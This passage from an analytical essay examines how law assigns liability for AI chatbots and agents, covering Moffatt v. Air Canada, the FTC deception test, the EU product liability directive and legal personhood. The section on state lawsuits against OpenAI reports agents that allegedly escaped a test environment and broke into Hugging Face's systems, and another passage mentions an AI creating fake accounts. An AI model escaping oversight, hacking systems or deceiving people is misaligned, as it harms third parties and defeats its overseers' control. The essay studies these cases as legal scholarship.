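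A person is negligent, and therefore at fault, if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Suppose a man drives at 60 miles per hour through thick fog, sincerely believing he is skilled enough to do so safely, and hits a cyclist. The court compares his driving with a reasonable driver's, and his belief is no defence.

A third method is to attribute one person's acts to another. In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the "principal", a narrower meaning than in philosophy. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks someone down while working, the employer has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. The same idea applies to contracts, including those that machines make. Under a Connecticut statute, two companies' programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it.

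Negligence gives the most support to a mind-independent account of wrongdoing, because it alone lets courts find a breach of duty without considering what the person intended. Strict liability determines who pays, and attribution makes one party answer for a wrong that another has already committed. An employer, for example, normally pays for a driver's accident only if the driver was at fault. But negligence still applies to people who are in control of what they do. If a driver hit a cyclist because of a sudden stroke that nobody could have foreseen, courts would generally not call him negligent. They would consider whether he was able to drive, even though they ignore what he thought of his driving. Thomson's and Scanlon's arguments have the same limit, since whether an agent can choose still matters in them even when its intentions do not.

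### Moffatt's claim

Moffatt won by showing negligence. The chatbot's answer invited customers who "have already travelled" to apply for the reduced fare, but it also linked to the page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the rule there, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The Civil Resolution Tribunal set the damages at the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 the flights would have cost at the reduced fare.

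Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not say what reasonable care would have involved or mention any missing test or ignored complaint. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the false answer and the airline's failure to explain it, which brings the decision close to strict liability. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The decision is better evidence of how readily an adjudicator will hold a company to its chatbot's words than of the exact legal rule.

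Companies are ordinarily liable for what their representatives tell customers on their behalf, so the airline was also wrong to argue that it was not liable for its agents, servants or representatives. Treating the chatbot as a representative would have helped Moffatt. For the airline to avoid liability, the chatbot would have had to be independent of it, which is hard to believe of something that answers customers' questions on the airline's own website.

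Rivers added that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. Moffatt's compensation therefore did not depend on the adaptability that Floridi and Sanders require of an agent.

### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal rules do depend on intention, and a company might avoid them by using a program in place of an employee. The American law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to prevent this. They hold that current AI programs do not have intentions as human beings do, and that the people and companies behind them should bear legal responsibility. They compare a program to an agent in the legal sense, with those people and companies as its principals.

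Ayres and Balkin propose that when a rule requires an intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. When a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would hold those who design, maintain or use a program liable for failing to take reasonable care. If the law already demands more, as it does of a trustee who must put a client's interests first, they would apply the stricter duty to AI as well. Their general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a program.

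Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. Suppose a user asks a language model to list a politician's crimes, and it invents several. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would compare the developer to the maker of a badly designed product, and ask whether the developer chose its training data carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would have a duty that depended on its role. Users would have to take reasonable steps to check the list before publishing it.

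This would make a developer liable for carelessness for which a newspaper could escape liability. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that newspapers have so much protection because people who fear a lawsuit over an honest mistake may keep quiet about things the public ought to hear. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program, which has no political liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

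But it may well frighten the developer, which could respond by making its model refuse to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose information. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not protect malicious defamation merely because some listeners want to hear it. That does not answer the objection, because the actual-malice rule exists to protect mistakes that are not malicious. A better reply would be that reasonable care does not mean perfection, so a developer would not have to pay for every error. Whether that would reassure developers enough would depend on how strictly courts applied the standard.

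The presumption of intention is also harder to justify than it looks. Ayres and Balkin support it with a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which treats a person who knows that an act is substantially certain to cause harm as having desired the harm. But knowledge is also a mental state, so a court would have to drop that requirement too before applying the rule to a program without a mind. The presumption would also cover too much. A medical program that recommends chemotherapy can foreseeably make patients sick, but it would be odd to say that it intends their sickness. The presumption may do little harm as a legal fiction for deciding who pays, but it doesn't establish whether the program did wrong.

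Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more selective, proposing factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal and developed their own strategies. Under this approach, Mythos 5's creation of fake accounts would be a much better candidate for intentional conduct than a single false answer about fares. Like Ward and colleagues' test for intention, the approach relies on what a system does.

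Another objection is that Ayres and Balkin would mostly regulate risk, whereas victims complain about particular harms. Kaminski warns in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation in general "comes with baggage". Ayres and Balkin's proposal for copyright shows some of the difficulty. A company that took reasonable steps to stop its model from copying protected works, such as filtering its output, could defend its practices as fair use even if the filter sometimes failed. This is a sensible way to judge the company's precautions, but a novelist whose chapter got past the filter would get no compensation and might still feel wronged.

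### Deceptive without intent

A claim of fraud usually requires proof that somebody meant to deceive, or at least did not care whether a statement was true. American consumer protection law is less demanding. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983), or Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair trading, gave three conditions for a deceptive practice:

1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
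2. It would be likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

None of these conditions requires an intent to deceive, so a seller who meant no harm can fail the test. Nobody has to have been deceived yet, either. The second condition protects sellers from unreasonable complaints. For example, a baker who sells "Danish pastry" is not liable just because a few customers think it comes from Denmark. Intention can still serve as evidence. If a seller meant an advertisement to convey a certain claim, the FTC presumes that reasonable consumers would understand it that way and that the claim matters to them.

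Maria's chatbot would probably fail the FTC's test for deception. What it said about the £5 million of cover was true, but the FTC considers the overall impression, and an omission that leaves the customer with a false impression can be deceptive. Since Maria had mentioned her heart operation, a reasonable person would take the answer to mean that the policy suited her, and this affected her decision to buy. Having the exclusion in the policy document might not help the insurer, since the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim.

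Officials have used this test for decades to identify deceptive conduct by its likely effect. It covers more than functional deception, because an honest error in an airline's file may mislead reasonable customers just as much as an answer that persists because it sells tickets. That breadth is reasonable for an agency whose job is to protect buyers. But because of it, the test cannot explain why a lie is worse than a mistake, which was the hardest problem for a mind-independent account of deception.

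### Who pays under European law

The European Union has rewritten its strict liability rules with AI in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the wording was "after 9 December". The old rules covered only products marketed before that day, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law.

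Software now counts as a product, and the preamble specifies that this includes AI systems, whose providers count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The companies in the supply chain are liable in different circumstances:

| Party | When it is liable for a defective product |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the finished system | Whenever the defect causes damage the directive covers, unless it proves one of the listed defences |
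| Developer of a model built into the system | If the model is defective and made the system defective, and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to it |
| Company that sells the system under its own name | As a manufacturer |
| Company that substantially modifies the system without the manufacturer's control, then markets it or puts it into service | As a manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part it did not affect |
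| Importer or authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment company, which stores and dispatches goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | If no liable party in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
| Company that only uses the system | Not under this directive |
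| The AI system | Never |

A deployer's liability therefore depends on what it has done with the system. An insurer that used another company's chatbot without changing it might not be liable under the directive. Maria's insurer adapted the model and retrained it every week. It could count as a manufacturer if those changes increased the danger and altered the product's purpose or performance in a way the developer had not foreseen, or if it presented the chatbot as its own product.

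If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then try to recover some of it from the others. This is close to what Floridi proposes in *Faultless responsibility*, but it lets the companies settle their shares after the victim is paid.

The directive also addresses Matthias's worry about machines that learn. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm which that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Even this defence depends on what anyone could have known rather than on what the manufacturer believed. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove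 the defence in some circumstances.

Yet neither Moffatt nor Maria could use these rules, even if they had bought from companies in the EU. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or to data that people don't use for work. The preamble excludes purely financial losses, although victims can still claim for these under other laws. Someone poisoned after a chatbot told them a dose was safe would have suffered harm that the directive covers. But the preamble also distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which is not. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer showed a defect in the software or was just false information.

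A second proposal would have helped people bringing other claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their damage. It would have introduced a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported that the Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October. Claims like Maria's therefore depend on each country's law of contract and negligence.

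### The states against OpenAI

In the United States, much of the recent litigation relies on consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to "rogue" agents that acted deceptively or committed computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them, according to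 Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT and treat the chatbot's answers as evidence that it was less safe than the company claimed. A court can rule on this accusation without deciding whether ChatGPT is a moral agent.

California sued a month later over an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls this "OpenAI's attack". Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, *Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the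 agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but the complaint alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

These suits still allege mental states, but they attribute them to OpenAI. California alleges that the company developed its models "knowingly" without adequate safeguards, and Idaho calls the company's behaviour reckless. The complaint describes the models' actions as "deceptive" and "adversarial" to show what OpenAI should have guarded against.

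### A standard for machines, a duty for people

In all these cases, the party that may have to pay is a person or a company. An airline can respond to a judgment by correcting its website and paying Moffatt. A chatbot might produce better answers after someone corrects it, but it has no money and no legal duties.

Floridi and Sanders could fairly reply that courts ignore machines because the courts' job is to compensate victims and deter offenders, neither of which requires a complete list of wrongdoers. The fact that nobody sues chatbots therefore doesn't prove that they cannot act wrongly, and the cases cannot settle the question either way.

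They do support a more modest claim, that we can describe an agent's conduct as the kind of thing the law forbids without deciding that the agent itself broke the law. A court can ask whether a careful salesperson would have told Maria about the exclusion, compare the chatbot's answer with that standard, and use the result to help decide whether the insurer is liable. The court applies the standard to what the chatbot did, without inquiring into its mind, and the duty to meet the standard belongs to the insurer. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison when it warns that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things "that would be illegal if performed by humans". The conditional wording compares the agents' conduct with human conduct without saying that the agents themselves would break the law.

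### Making the machine a legal person

Supporters of legal personhood for AI can answer that the law confers the ability to owe duties and pay. A company has no brain or feelings of its own, yet it can own property, sign contracts, appear in court and pay damages. Legislators could give an AI system the same abilities and require it to hold assets or insurance. This would be most useful for a system with no operator, such as the hypothetical AI that trades shares through its own bank accounts after its creator has died. Its victims could at least claim against those accounts.

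Companies are an imperfect model for AI agents. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders. Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers, all of which have people whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act for themselves but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person is responsible for them. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with them. If nobody controls the trading AI, declaring it a person does not give anyone a way to make it obey a court.

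Personhood could also make matters worse where there is an operator. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a separate legal entity, and the only one liable, Moffatt might have won $812.02 from a defendant with no money. An insurer could set up its sales chatbot as a legal person with only £100, keep the premiums and leave customers to sue the chatbot. Legislators could prevent this by making the insurer liable too or by requiring enough insurance. Those rules would then protect the customers, and it is unclear what the chatbot's personhood would add.

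Gervais and Nay reach much the same conclusion. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their paper, they separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its actions. Attribution "can operate without status", so a court can treat what the system does as the conduct of a developer, deployer or user without making the system a legal person.

Legal personhood would not settle the moral question either. An idol can own the land its temple stands on, and a river can have a claim against a company that pollutes it, but few people think either could do wrong. If a legislature made Maria's chatbot a legal person, she would have another defendant to sue, but whether the chatbot had wronged her would still depend on whether moral considerations could have guided its answer.
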